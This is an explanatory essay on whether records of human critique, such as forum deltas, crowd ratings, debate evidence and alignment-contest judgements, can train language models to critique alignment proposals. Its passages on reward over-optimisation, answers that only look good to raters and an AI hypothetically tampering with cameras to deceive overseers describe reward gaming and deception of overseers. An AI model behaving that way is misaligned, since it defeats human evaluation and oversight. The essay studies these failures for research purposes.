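# Can records of human adversarial critique train models to critique alignment proposals?

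## What a trained critic would have to do

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of its work begins as an alignment proposal, a written plan or research idea for reaching that goal or a step towards it. A proposal may be a one-page description of a single experiment or a whole method for training systems that nobody has built yet. Other researchers then look for faults in it. A critique is a text that tries to show a specific fault in another text, and people have written many of them in forum threads, peer reviews and debates. A language model, a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text, can learn to write critiques too. Such a model is called a critic. Training on old critiques may not teach a critic to find real faults in an alignment proposal, because it may learn only to imitate their tone.

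### Why researchers want one

Some alignment problems hardly need a critic, because an experiment can show whether a proposed solution works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten known failures that have public benchmarks, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). An agent could test an idea by training a small model for about half an hour and checking its score, then move on to the next. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

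Proposals about more capable systems seldom allow this. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how far the results apply to the more capable system. In physics, later experiments tend to expose a wrong judgement, but in alignment the correction could come after a dangerous system is already in use. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls the part of the field that can rely on neither experiment nor proof "conceptual", and describes the way people evaluate it as "just thinking about it". The same lack of feedback led Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning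 Index*, to measure how well models handle arguments, since people have little else to go on when answering such questions.

Some theorists use criticism as their working method. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), writes in *My research methodology* that he alternates between thinking up an alignment method and thinking up a plausible story of how it fails. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* turns this into a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it works badly.

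Good breakers are scarce. The field has perhaps several hundred full-time technical researchers, and most of them are busy with their own work. Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, managing editors of a new Alignment Journal, write in *An alignment journal coming soon* that peer review in the field is fragmented and that some kinds of work lack a pool of suitable reviewers. Online forums are fast, but according to *An alignment journal features and policies* they often provide no deep expert review except for the most popular posts. The journal plans to address this by paying reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per review.

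Efforts to automate alignment research add to the demand for trained critics. Researchers dispute whether anyone can evaluate this research well enough to automate it, but Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tampered ML* that any such effort would need models that can criticise, rank or filter experiments before anyone runs them. Some developers already use models this way. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), one language model acts as "expert critic" while another learns to write 1,000-word plans for alignment experiments. The planner will learn to write flawed plans if the critic rewards them.

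### One proposal and four objections

Imagine that a researcher posts this proposal:

> A model called the writer answers research questions. A copy of it, called the checker, lists the problems it finds in each answer. Three people receive this list and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. We train the writer to earn higher ratings. Because the checker is as capable as the writer, the raters will hear of every serious problem, and the writer cannot gain from answers that merely look good. Our budget covers four ratings per answer.

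The example is invented, but OpenAI explored the idea in 2022. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* describes the concern that a model trained on unaided human ratings may learn to produce answers that look good but contain errors people keep missing. OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and raters who saw those critiques found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than raters who didn't.

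Four readers reply to the proposal.

| Objection | True? | Central? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The checker is a copy of the writer. Where a gap in training leads the writer into an error, the checker has the same gap and will probably list nothing. Raters will score those answers highly, and training will produce more of them." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The checker sets the ratings, so no human judgement enters the training." | No | It would be, if true | Yes |
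| "Three people rate each answer, but the budget covers four ratings." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Nothing here shows that the method would still work on far more capable models." | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the objection about the copied checker exposes a substantive flaw, meaning a real fault that would force a change in the proposal if its author conceded it. The author would have to train the checker differently or withdraw the promise that raters will hear of every serious problem. The other replies are surface objections, which are false, trivial, or general enough to fit almost any proposal. A critic that produced them in fluent prose, with a quotation or two, could look competent.

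### True, central and specific

The objection about who sets the ratings is false, and a careful reader can see that in seconds by checking the proposal. Claims about how AI systems behave take more work to check. Bowkis and colleagues list shared weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a model), shared data and shared training among the reasons why the outputs of AI agents may go wrong together, which supports the objection about the copied checker. But OpenAI's models did find flaws in their own summaries, so a copy can be useful as a checker. The objection holds against the word "every" in the proposal, but it would have been false if the reader had written that the checker would never help.

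Some objections are impossible to test. Christiano has one against all plans in which AI assistants help people evaluate an AI. Suppose the AI learns a model of the world so intricate that no assistant can explain it. That model predicts both what the cameras will show and what happens out of their sight. The AI could then choose a plan that tampers with the cameras and shows the raters a convincing fiction, and the assistants would lack the information needed to expose it. In *My research methodology*, Christiano counts such a story against a method if it is plausible, meaning that it contradicts nothing he knows about the world. He checks this by filling in details. Another of his failure stories failed this check because it required an AI to simulate physics in full detail, including the computer running the simulation, which is impossible. He found a more modest version that kept the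 difficulty. A reader who had voted for the original story would have endorsed an impossible scenario for mostly good reasons.

The objection about the budget is true but makes no difference to the proposal. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), in which expert raters score critiques on several scales, defines centrality as how bad it would be for a text if the claims under attack turned out false. That depends on how the text's claims support its conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, a conclusion follows if either of two independent claims is true, and each has a 50% chance, so the conclusion has a 75% chance. Refuting one claim lowers that to 50%, a loss of one third. If the researcher in the invented case had also hired outside specialists to re-examine a sample of answers, the same objection about the copied checker would matter less.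 A critic therefore cannot learn to judge centrality from critiques alone, because it also has to understand the proposal.

An objection can be central without being fatal. A different checker might well repair the invented proposal, but the objection would still deserve full credit because the plan as posted would have gone wrong. Cooper and colleagues likewise tell their raters to give a high score to a critique that exposes an obvious loophole in an alignment technique, even if the loophole is easy to patch.

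The remaining complaint, about more capable models, is true and important, but it applies to almost any alignment proposal. Under the same raters' instructions, a critique that says only that a text does not justify its claims generally scores zero. To make the complaint specific, the reader would have to name the step that would fail. For example, once answers run to fifty pages of mathematics, raters may no longer be able to tell whether a problem on the checker's list is real, so the list would stop informing the ratings. That objection is specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope* sets a similar standard for submissions to the Alignment Journal, inviting conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong".

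All three properties have to belong to the same claim. A critique might make a mistaken objection to the promise about serious problems and a correct but minor one about the budget. It would then contain something true, something central and plenty of detail from the text without weakening the proposal.

### From records to a critic

Training starts with records that each pair a text with a critique of it. Most records also carry a label, which training treats as the measure of the critique's quality. The label may be a vote count, a reviewer's rating, or a note that the critique changed somebody's mind. These labels may not reflect whether a critique has the three properties above. If the replies to the invented proposal were forum comments, the complaint about more capable models might get the most votes just because many readers share the worry. Careful labeling is slow. Cooper and colleagues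 report that an expert needs about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a critique of even a short text.

The simplest way to use the records is to train a model to imitate the critiques. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer shows the model a proposal with a recorded critique and adjusts the model's weights to make each successive word of the critique more probable. Over thousands of examples, this teaches the model to produce similar text, but it does not by itself teach the model which critiques were good. A model trained on all four replies in equal numbers would learn to write all four kinds. Trainers can first remove the examples labeled as poor, which helps to the extent that the labels are right.

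Reinforcement learning trains a model on critiques it writes itself. Some procedure scores each critique, and training makes high-scoring critiques more likely. People cannot score hundreds of thousands of critiques, so developers often train a reward model on labelled examples to predict the scores people would give.

The reward model is an imperfect stand-in. At first, its score and the true quality of the critiques usually rise together. Past some point, the score keeps rising while quality falls, because training favours the kinds of critique that the reward model overrates, a problem called over-optimization. The writer in the invented proposal faces the same hazard, except that human raters take the place of the reward model. Bowkis and colleagues make the general point that optimising for approval concentrates the surviving errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

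The reward model has often learned a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right label in the training data but isn't the reason for it. Cooper and colleagues warn of such cues in their own dataset. The long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are nearly always strong, and critiques by language models are disproportionately weak, so a reward model could score well by recognising who wrote each critique. Ebadian and colleagues found models relying on subtler cues when comparing experiment designs. One model chose a design that leaked information to the method under test, on the ground that the design disclosed the leak.

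Outside alignment, *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a critic of machine-learning ideas by imitation and then by reward. The untrained model, Qwen-3.5-9B, was right on 49.9% of about 1,500 test examples. Supervised fine-tuning on roughly 11,000 critiques raised its accuracy to 62.4%, and reinforcement learning on another 15,500 examples raised it to 66.7%. But a different language model wrote the critiques, so no human records were involved. The labels for reinforcement learning came from running the ideas, and conceptual alignment proposals offer no such labels.

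A tester can then plant a known error in a text and see whether the critic reports it. The tester should also count false alarms, since a critic that objected to every sentence would catch every planted error. The last step is to apply the critic's skill to a new subject. Most records of human critique are about subjects other than alignment, and a critic that can find flaws in an essay on tax policy may not know that a copied model shares the gaps of its original.

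### Writing a critique and rating one

Many experiments that seem to be about critics test judges instead, meaning models or people that rate critiques or proposals. Given the four replies above, a judge has to recognise that the one about the copied checker is the best, whereas a critic has to come up with that objection from the proposal alone. Judging is also easier to score, because a tester can compare the verdict with an expert's, while a critique may be good in a way that no expert anticipated.

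Set-ups differ in how much they help the judge. Ebadian and colleagues show a model an experiment design and a copy with a planted flaw, where the typical edit changes about 2% of the words. The model must work out how the edit affects the experiment, but comparing the two versions shows it where to look. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ask models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model can answer correctly without naming a fault in either proposal.

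A model's success at judging answers may therefore overstate its skill at criticising them, and there is some direct evidence that it does. OpenAI found in 2022 that its models were better at telling whether their own answers were flawed than at writing a critique that showed the flaw, and the gap did not appear to narrow in larger models. Those models are old and the task was summarising, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

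The two skills are also connected in training and testing, where a judge often scores the critic. Cooper and colleagues include only judging in their index so far, but they also have a method for scoring written critiques: one model writes a new critique of a text, and another rates it after seeing the rubric and the existing critiques of that text with their expert ratings. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate. Any cue that misled the rating model into overrating a critique would raise the critic's score.

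## Records of human critique and what their labels measure

The largest records of people attacking each other's arguments have little to do with alignment. They come from an internet forum where strangers try to change each other's minds, from paid crowd workers who rate short arguments, and from school and university debating. Critiques of alignment proposals are much scarcer, and few are labeled.

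### Changed minds on Reddit

r/ChangeMyView is a section of the discussion site Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. It opened in January 2013 and had more than 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). Posters must explain their view in at least 500 characters and respond to the people who challenge it. When a reply changes a poster's mind, the poster answers with the Greek letter delta and explains how and why.

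This record is useful for training critics because several people attack the same text and the poster awards each delta to a particular reply. The poster's own reasoning is under attack, so a delta resembles the concession that defines a substantive flaw. But posters can concede to a bad argument or reject a good one.

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) examined which features of wording go with a delta, using about 20,600 discussions from the forum that contained some 1.26 million posts and replies. For each challenger who won a delta, the researchers found the unsuccessful challenger in the same discussion whose opening reply shared the most vocabulary with the winner's. The two replies tended to make similar claims, so comparing them brought out differences in how people expressed those claims. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on 3,456 of these pairs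 to pick the winner, and tested it on 807.

Picking the winner by length alone was right about 60% of the time when comparing opening replies, and 66% when counting everything the challenger wrote in the exchange. Winning replies also tended to have more links, hedges, paragraphs and italics, and calmer words. Many of these features come with length. When the researchers cut the longer opening reply to the length of the shorter one, style became a much weaker predictor of which reply won.

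Another set of features, which compared the reply's vocabulary with the original post's, also survived the cut and predicted the winner about 65% of the time. Successful replies used different content words from the poster but a similar mix of function words such as "the" and "of". New content words may mean that the challenger raised something the poster had missed, as a good critique would, but a model could also learn to use new words without making a new point.

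Some predictors of success had nothing to do with the text. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. A little back-and-forth with the poster was associated with success, but after five rounds the chance of a delta was close to zero.

Tan and colleagues showed that a program can predict deltas better than chance without following the argument, and a reward model trained on deltas could do the same. Their results can't show that posters reward style over substance, because the study focused on style, left out reasoning strategies and made no causal claims.

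One of their pairs shows how hard a delta can be to interpret. A poster argued that people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. One challenger asked who decides what counts as reckless, and how courts would assign blame after a crash. The other won the delta by describing a driver at 35 miles per hour sharing a lane with one who wants to go 65. Both objections are reasonable, but a traffic lawyer might well have preferred the first, because it challenges the exception that the whole plan depends on.

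*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) links success on the forum to agreement between the values that the poster and the commenter express. A delta may therefore also depend partly on whether the two happen to express similar values.

### Arguments rated by crowds

Asking several people to rate each argument makes the label less dependent on one reader. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, took short arguments from two debate websites and paired those on the same side of the same question. Five crowd workers judged each of 16,927 pairs, at a total cost of $5,520. The workers chose the more convincing argument and gave a reason. Their instructions included "do not judge the truth of the proposition".

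In one pair of arguments, both writers supported compulsory physical education. The first wrote that 112,000 people had died so far that year from lack of physical activity. The second wrote that some children, especially rich ones, understand nothing else. Four of the five workers preferred the first argument, and one gave as a reason that it "uses statistics". The workers didn't have to check the statistic, so training a critic on such labels would reward it for including numbers much more than for getting them right.

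The largest collection of this kind came out of IBM's Project Debater, a system that debated a champion human debater in public. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) paid people to write 30,497 arguments on 71 controversial topics, each at most 210 characters long. Ten raters per argument said whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, whatever their own opinion. An earlier IBM paper, *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), produced about 6,300 individually rated arguments and 14,000 compared pairs.

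The raters' agreement on quality was low, averaging 0.12 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on whether an argument was for or against the motion averaged 0.83, so they were evidently reading the text. Combining their votes into a score for each argument helps, but mainly when the scores are far apart. When two arguments' scores differed by more than 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, a new group of raters always preferred the higher-scoring one, excluding pairs that split the new group, but fewer than 1% of pairs differed by that much. When the scores differed by 0.25 or less, the new group agreed with them only 66% of the time.

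The label separates clear, relevant arguments from muddled ones. "I think the same as you, they should ban" scored 0.09 as an argument against payday loans, while a sentence about interest rates that trap people in debt scored the maximum of 1. But an economist who found a flaw in the argument about interest rates would have no way to record it. Gretz and colleagues also had three experienced annotators grade 100 arguments on ten aspects of quality, after dropping credibility and reasonableness from the list. The top and bottom arguments differed most in relevance to the issue and in effectiveness at persuading.

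A more basic limitation for training a critic is that most arguments in these collections support or oppose a motion, such as a ban on payday loans, without responding to another person's reasoning. A model could learn from them what a persuasive sentence looks like without having to find the weak step in a text.

### Competitive debate

Debaters do have to answer an opponent, and they produce a lot of written evidence. *DebateSum* (Roush and Balaji, 2020) contains 187,386 pieces of evidence that American competitors compiled over seven years. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) contains more than 3.5 million documents from the seasons between 2014 and 2022. Teams copy from each other, so a version without near-duplicates has about 756,000 entries.

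Most of this text is quoted from published sources. Debaters call each item a card, which is an excerpt under a one-line summary of what it is supposed to prove. They often write the summary first and then look for a source to fit it. One card that Roush and colleagues reproduce quotes a sociologist to support the claim that capitalist accumulation is unsustainable and causes extinction. A team can use such a card against many policies, so it is close to a surface objection.

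The cards also lack a quality label. Experienced debaters judge whether an excerpt supports its summary and how well it will withstand the obvious replies, but according to Roush and colleagues these judgements are "almost never written down". They had a language model annotate 85,600 cards in 25 categories, including resistance to counter-arguments. A critic trained on these cards would learn from the model's annotations, which Roush and colleagues warn nobody has checked against expert raters at scale.

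*DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) contains transcripts of 32 tournament debates, with the judges' official scores for all 256 speeches and the team rankings. Competitors in this format have 15 minutes to prepare without internet access, so they argue from principles and plausible scenarios more than from facts. Under the judging manual, judges are supposed to act as "ordinary intelligent voters" and discount specialist concepts that a speaker hasn't explained. The scores therefore reflect experienced judges' estimates of what would persuade a sensible layperson.

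The scores are coarse even as a measure of that. The scale runs from 50 to 100, but scores average about 80, with a standard deviation of only 2.7. Each score also covers a whole seven-minute speech, so if a speaker makes one strong point and three poor ones, the record doesn't show which of them the judge rewarded.

On DebateArt, a site for written debates between two people, users vote separately on arguments, sources and language. *Debatrix* (2024) includes a sample of these debates, of which 67% were tied on sources and 66% on language, but only 11% on arguments. Perhaps voters distinguish the argument from its presentation when a form asks them to. They may also leave sources and language tied because checking sources takes work.

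### Critiques of alignment plans

AI-Plans, a website that collects alignment plans and criticisms of them, has run contests for the best critiques. The first, in August 2023, had a $500 prize fund. Its five judging criteria required critiques to represent the plan correctly, identify a precise problem, communicate it clearly, back it with evidence and raise something new. Participants submitted and refined more than 40 critiques, and 11 went to judging. Kabir Kumar, the site's founder, then had to ask for more judges. A second contest drew more than 70 submissions.

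In a contest that December, the judges didn't see who had written each critique. Most judges gave separate marks out of ten for accuracy and communication. The published results cover fifteen critiques of eight papers and posts.

Two entries criticised an OpenAI paper on weak-to-strong generalization, a method in which a smaller model produces the training labels for a larger one. The first praised the presentation and then listed several weaknesses, including that a chess benchmark was irrelevant and that test material had probably leaked into the models' training data. The second made a single argument, that the larger model might learn to report what its supervisor would believe instead of what is true. The two behaviours look identical on every statement the supervisor can evaluate correctly, so the training doesn't clearly favour the honest one.

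Three judges gave the first entry 9, 7 and 4 for accuracy. A fourth gave it 2 overall, calling it superficial and wrong about chess, and slightly preferred the second entry because it at least tried to reach the deeper problems. Another judge gave the second entry 2 for accuracy because it relied on concepts the judge considered vague. The first entry averaged 6.3 and took third place in the contest, while the second averaged 3.6. These averages weighted communication and accuracy equally.

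The judges disagreed even more about a critique of a plan for provably safe AI. The critique mainly argued that a proof about a simplified description of the world may fail in the real one. One judge gave it 8.5 for accuracy and another gave it 0. The second judge thought it was the wrong objection because no provable statement about a highly capable program would be enough to establish that the program is safe. That is a complaint about centrality, although the 0 was given for accuracy. A model trained on these marks could not learn from them that the judges were answering different questions.

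The Alignment Research Center (ARC) produced a different kind of record with its contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. A proposal qualified if none of the counterexamples ARC had already described would break it. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight people. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000.

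A prize in this contest is a label on a proposal, and the critiques are the counterexamples. ARC sorted the main families of proposals by the counterexamples that applied to them. These pairings are valuable for training because each joins a real proposal to an objection that experts believe defeats it. But many entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, so a handful of counterexamples covers many proposals, and a critic could memorise them. Several entrants also found counterexamples that were new to ARC, but the rules offered prizes only for training strategies.

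Comment threads contain more criticism than the contests do, but far fewer labels. On the forum LessWrong, under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted two rough ideas that ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered, and asked for an explanation. Other comments in the thread are about deadlines, and a trainer would have to filter them out. In another exchange, a researcher replied to a proposal that left the hardest step to future experts in reading neural networks. The researcher argued that any concrete version of that step would be easy to break, while a version that merely trusted the experts would fail if they thought of nothing clever. This objection to a central step is specific, but the thread contains no verdict on it. Readers can vote on comments, and an author sometimes concedes a point in a reply, which is close to a delta. Someone would still have to find those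 concessions and check what each one was about.

Among the alignment records, the contest marks and the ELK counterexamples have usable labels, but there are so few that they are better suited to testing a critic than to training one. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of expert ratings to test critics. Scientific peer reviews are plentiful, but their scores grade the paper, and hardly anyone grades the review. TASTE likewise contains researchers' preferences between proposals, not ratings of critiques.

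### One critique, four labels

| What the label records | Where it occurs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A reader was persuaded | Deltas on r/ChangeMyView; the speech scores of Tiwari and colleagues, as a judge's estimate of what would persuade a voter | Whether the reader should have been persuaded |
| A crowd approved | The ratings of Habernal and Gurevych and of Gretz and colleagues; votes on DebateArt and on forum comments | Whether the argument is true, and whether it matters to the text under attack |
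| An expert found the critique sound | Marks in the AI-Plans contests; ARC's matching of counterexamples to proposals; the ratings of Cooper and colleagues | Whether another expert would agree |
| Nothing | The cards of Roush and Balaji and most of those of Roush and colleagues; comments without votes or replies | Whether the critique is any good |

The same critique can receive very different labels, as the invented proposal about the writer and the checker illustrates. Suppose the proposal's author posts it on a forum that awards deltas, and someone replies that nothing shows the method would work on far more capable models. The author, who had only been thinking about current models, finds the point convincing and awards a delta. Crowd workers also like the reply because it is clear and needs no technical background. An expert who follows the rating instructions of Cooper and colleagues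 gives it a very low score for being too general.

The objection that the checker shares the writer's gaps could receive the opposite labels. An expert might rate it highly, while crowd workers might find "a gap in training" hard to follow and prefer something simpler. The author might reply that they always planned to train the checker separately and just forgot to say so in the post. They would then award no delta because their view hasn't changed, even though the proposal has to.

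Trainers who optimise for persuasion assume that such cases are rare. Deltas might track soundness fairly closely in a field where authors are experts and argue in good faith. Nobody can tell from the deltas alone whether they do, because r/ChangeMyView has no expert labels to compare them with.

### Who replies and who gets the credit

Readers also respond to the speaker's reputation. *Influence via Ethos* (Manzoor, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studied more than a million online debates over seven years and estimated that ten extra reputation points raise the chance of persuading someone by 31% over the platform's average. Good debaters earn more points and also write better arguments, so a plain comparison would exaggerate the effect. The study addressed this by using differences in reputation that came from how much competition people had faced in earlier debates, and by controlling for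 the text of the arguments. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) describes the same difficulty with votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

*Status Biases in Deliberation Online* (Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery, 2022) reports a randomised experiment that avoids this problem. r/ChangeMyView normally displays the number of deltas a person has won next to their username. In the winter of 2020–21, the researchers hid this number for a random half of 19,965 challengers. Among people with more than about 40 deltas, hiding it reduced the rate of persuasion by 41%. Among those with roughly 10 to 40, hiding it raised the rate by 84%, perhaps because posters see a middling score as a bad sign. Most challengers had fewer than 10, and for them it made no detectable difference. The top group had only 229 members, so the size of that effect is uncertain, but the middle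 group was larger and the evidence for its effect is stronger.

Deleting usernames from the training text wouldn't remove this bias, because the posters had already seen the scores when they awarded the deltas. Names have to be hidden before anyone judges, as in the December contest at AI-Plans.

The same experiment shows that participation is uneven. Seventy-two challengers, each with at least 100 earlier deltas, accounted for about 15% of all challenges and 17% of the changed views. A model trained on winning replies would learn a good deal from these few people's habits. Alignment has an even smaller pool of critics. One judge in the December contest declined to rate a critique because an author of the plan was the judge's postdoctoral mentor. Critics also choose their targets, so a proposal without replies may be sound, or it may be too dull or technical to attract any.

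Only about 6% of the 37,524 challenges during the experiment changed the poster's view, so most critiques never get a positive label. The rest include weak arguments, but probably also good ones that repeated a point the poster had already conceded or that the poster never read. Tan and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using only discussions in which the poster was still replying after at least three unsuccessful challenges. A trainer who skips this filter and counts every reply without a delta as bad could mislabel good critiques. For example, if the objection about the copied checker arrived after the author had stopped reading, the model would be trained not to write it.

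## What models learn when trained to analyse arguments

Models can be trained to identify how the argument in a text fits together, using data that doesn't depend on who was persuaded. A critic needs this skill to tell whether an objection is central. The main method is argument mining, the automatic detection of claims, premises and the links between them in ordinary text. Models have scored highly at it, but some of those scores came from recognising vocabulary rather than the structure of the argument.

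### Taking an argument apart

Two sentences from the invented proposal about the writer and the checker can serve as an example:

The checker is as capable as the writer, so the raters will hear of every serious problem, and the writer cannot gain from answers that merely look good. Our budget covers four ratings per answer.

Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, divide argument mining into three tasks of increasing difficulty. The model first separates argument from other text. Here it should set aside the sentence about the budget, which supports nothing else in the passage. The model then labels the parts of the argument. The main claim is that the writer cannot gain from answers that merely look good, and its premise is that the raters will hear of every serious problem. That premise is also a claim, because the checker's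 ability is supposed to support it. Finally, the model determines whether one part supports another, attacks it or does neither. The result is a chain from the checker's ability, through what the raters hear, to what the writer can gain.

A critic also has to identify which steps in the chain are weak. The checker's ability is hard to dispute, since a copy of the writer is presumably as capable as the writer. The step from equal ability to full reporting is weaker, because it depends on the unstated premise that a model as capable as the writer will notice every serious problem in the writer's answers. The objection about the copied checker is directed at this premise. The next step also has an unstated premise, that raters who hear of a problem will lower their ratings.

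In argument theory, a warrant is a premise that justifies the step from evidence to a claim. Writers usually leave warrants unstated, so a model that only labels the sentences in a text will miss them.

### High scores from cue words

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test in which a model is given a claim and a reason and must choose the right warrant from two candidates. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would make the reason support the opposite claim. The paper concluded that looking at words and phrases was not enough to solve the task.

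Two years later, *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested BERT, a leading language model of the time, after fine-tuning it on the task's 1,210 training examples. In its best run, BERT chose the right warrant 77% of the time, three points below people without training in the task. When the researchers removed the claims and reasons, leaving only the two warrants, BERT's best run still scored 71%.

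The explanation was that certain common words appeared more often in the right warrants. The strongest cue was "not". In 64% of all items, only one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was the right one in 61% of those items. A model that picked the warrant with "not" whenever only one contained it, and guessed otherwise, would get about 57% of items right without reading the claims. Combining several cues could raise the score further.

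Niven and Kao removed this advantage by giving every item a twin with the same reason and warrants but a negated claim. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant becomes the one that says all other search engines redirect to it. The cue now misleads the model as often as it helps:

| | Items where "not" appears in only one warrant | Right answers from choosing "not" | Right answers from guessing the rest | Score |
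|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 original items | 64 | 39 | 18 of 36 | 57% |
| Their 100 twins | 64 | 25 | 18 of 36 | 43% |
| All 200 items | 128 | 64 | 36 of 72 | 50% |

The same happens to any rule that uses only the warrants, because it gives both twins the same answer and one of those answers has to be wrong. On the balanced test, BERT averaged 50%, which is chance, and its best run scored 53%.

BERT is small and old by current standards, and newer models do better on the original task. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 0.91 out of 1 after seeing four examples. Four examples are too few to reveal which words go with right answers in this dataset, so the model probably follows these short arguments. But the items have been public for years, and the model may have seen some of them in training.

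### From one dataset to another

A model that critiques alignment proposals would have to analyse texts unlike most of its training data. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested how well argument mining works on texts unlike the training data. They reviewed 52 datasets and kept 17, which include scientific abstracts, student essays, presidential debates, company earnings calls and posts from r/ChangeMyView. The task was to decide whether a sentence is an argument, which is the simplest task in argument mining. They drew 1,700 sentences from each dataset, half of them arguments.

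The study trained BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. It also included WRAP, whose developers had given it extra practice in distinguishing inference from information in tweets. The measure was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed arguments and false detections. Coin-flipping would score about 0.5.

The best models averaged 0.79 on test sentences from the dataset they were trained on. On sentences from other datasets, 97% of the scores fell below that average and 62% fell below 0.65. Some transfers worked, often between similar sources. For example, BERT scored 0.82 on medical abstracts after training on scientific literature about sustainable development.

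To see what the models relied on, Feger and colleagues deleted punctuation, function words and connectives such as "because" and "therefore", which removed about half of each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily", which keeps the topic but loses most of the reasoning. In the transfer experiments, the deletion lowered the scores of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT by at most 0.02. WRAP's score fell by 0.05, to the same level as the others. Even within a single dataset, the best score often barely changed. On the r/ChangeMyView sentences, it fell from 0.67 to 0.65.

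By contrast, the labels in one dataset depended on the presence of a few expressions, such as "so", "if" and "but". Deleting these expressions cut the best score from 0.96 to 0.59. Learning them was of little use elsewhere, and models trained on this dataset never scored above 0.63 on another dataset.

The deletion test doesn't prove that the models ignored structure, because content words also carry some of it. A reader can guess that "increase routes" is a recommendation, for example. The datasets also define arguments differently, which could explain the poor transfer. Some count any stance on an issue as a claim, while others require a conclusion, so a model that had learned one definition perfectly would still lose points under another.

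When the models were trained on sixteen datasets and tested on the seventeenth, their average scores rose from between 0.56 and 0.61 to between 0.63 and 0.66. Deleting the function words now lowered the scores of BERT and RoBERTa by 0.03 each, so both relied on those words a little more than before. The gain may come from the amount of training text as well as its variety, and on every dataset the models still did worse than models trained on it directly. This suggests that training a critic on a mixture of debates, reviews and forum threads would help, but would not replace training on examples from alignment.

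Current models need less training for such tasks. Pietroń and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, without giving it training examples, whether sentences supported a position, opposed it or made no argument. On a dataset of eight controversial topics, it was right 78.0% of the time, compared with about 58% for an earlier system based on BERT. On debate-site arguments that were all either for or against a thesis, it reached 91.9%. Its errors, and those of the other models tested, clustered around implicit criticism, complicated arguments and matching an argument to a specific claim. These are common in discussions of alignment proposals, where an objection may depend on an unstated premise. Answers also changed with the wording of the prompt.

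### Making unstated premises explicit

Argument reconstruction goes further than labelling sentences by writing out everything an argument needs, including what its author left unsaid. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this automatically and tested whether learning to reconstruct arguments helps models with other tasks.

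A language model checks a text for fallacies, lists its premises and conclusion, and translates the list into formal logic. A separate program checks whether the premises entail the conclusion and removes any premise that no proof needs. The model translates the result back into English, and a judge model checks that it is accurate, complete and free of padding. If a check fails, the system tries again using the feedback.

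One text in the paper argues that abortion should be allowed because contraception is, and both prevent a potential human being from developing. The system's first attempt included a premise about every practice with this effect. The judge rejected it because it would also cover abstinence, which the author clearly didn't mean. The second attempt compared only the two practices, with the premise that if they are alike in this respect and we allow one, we should allow the other. A critic could dispute that premise directly.

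The logical check is easy to pass. Inductive arguments and analogies don't entail their conclusions, so the system adds a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which makes almost any argument valid. The reconstruction is useful to a critic only if the author relied on the added premise, and this depends on the judge model. A human expert checked the judge's comparisons between pairs of reconstructions and found that 89% were correct.

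Ryu and colleagues used the system to make Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 arguments with their reconstructions. The arguments come from debate handbooks, newspaper columns, a website of pros and cons, an earlier study of persuasion, and language models. People wrote about 43% of them. On average, an argument has eight premises, 41% of them unstated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reconstructions, so a model trained on Arguinas learns from another model's analysis of the arguments.

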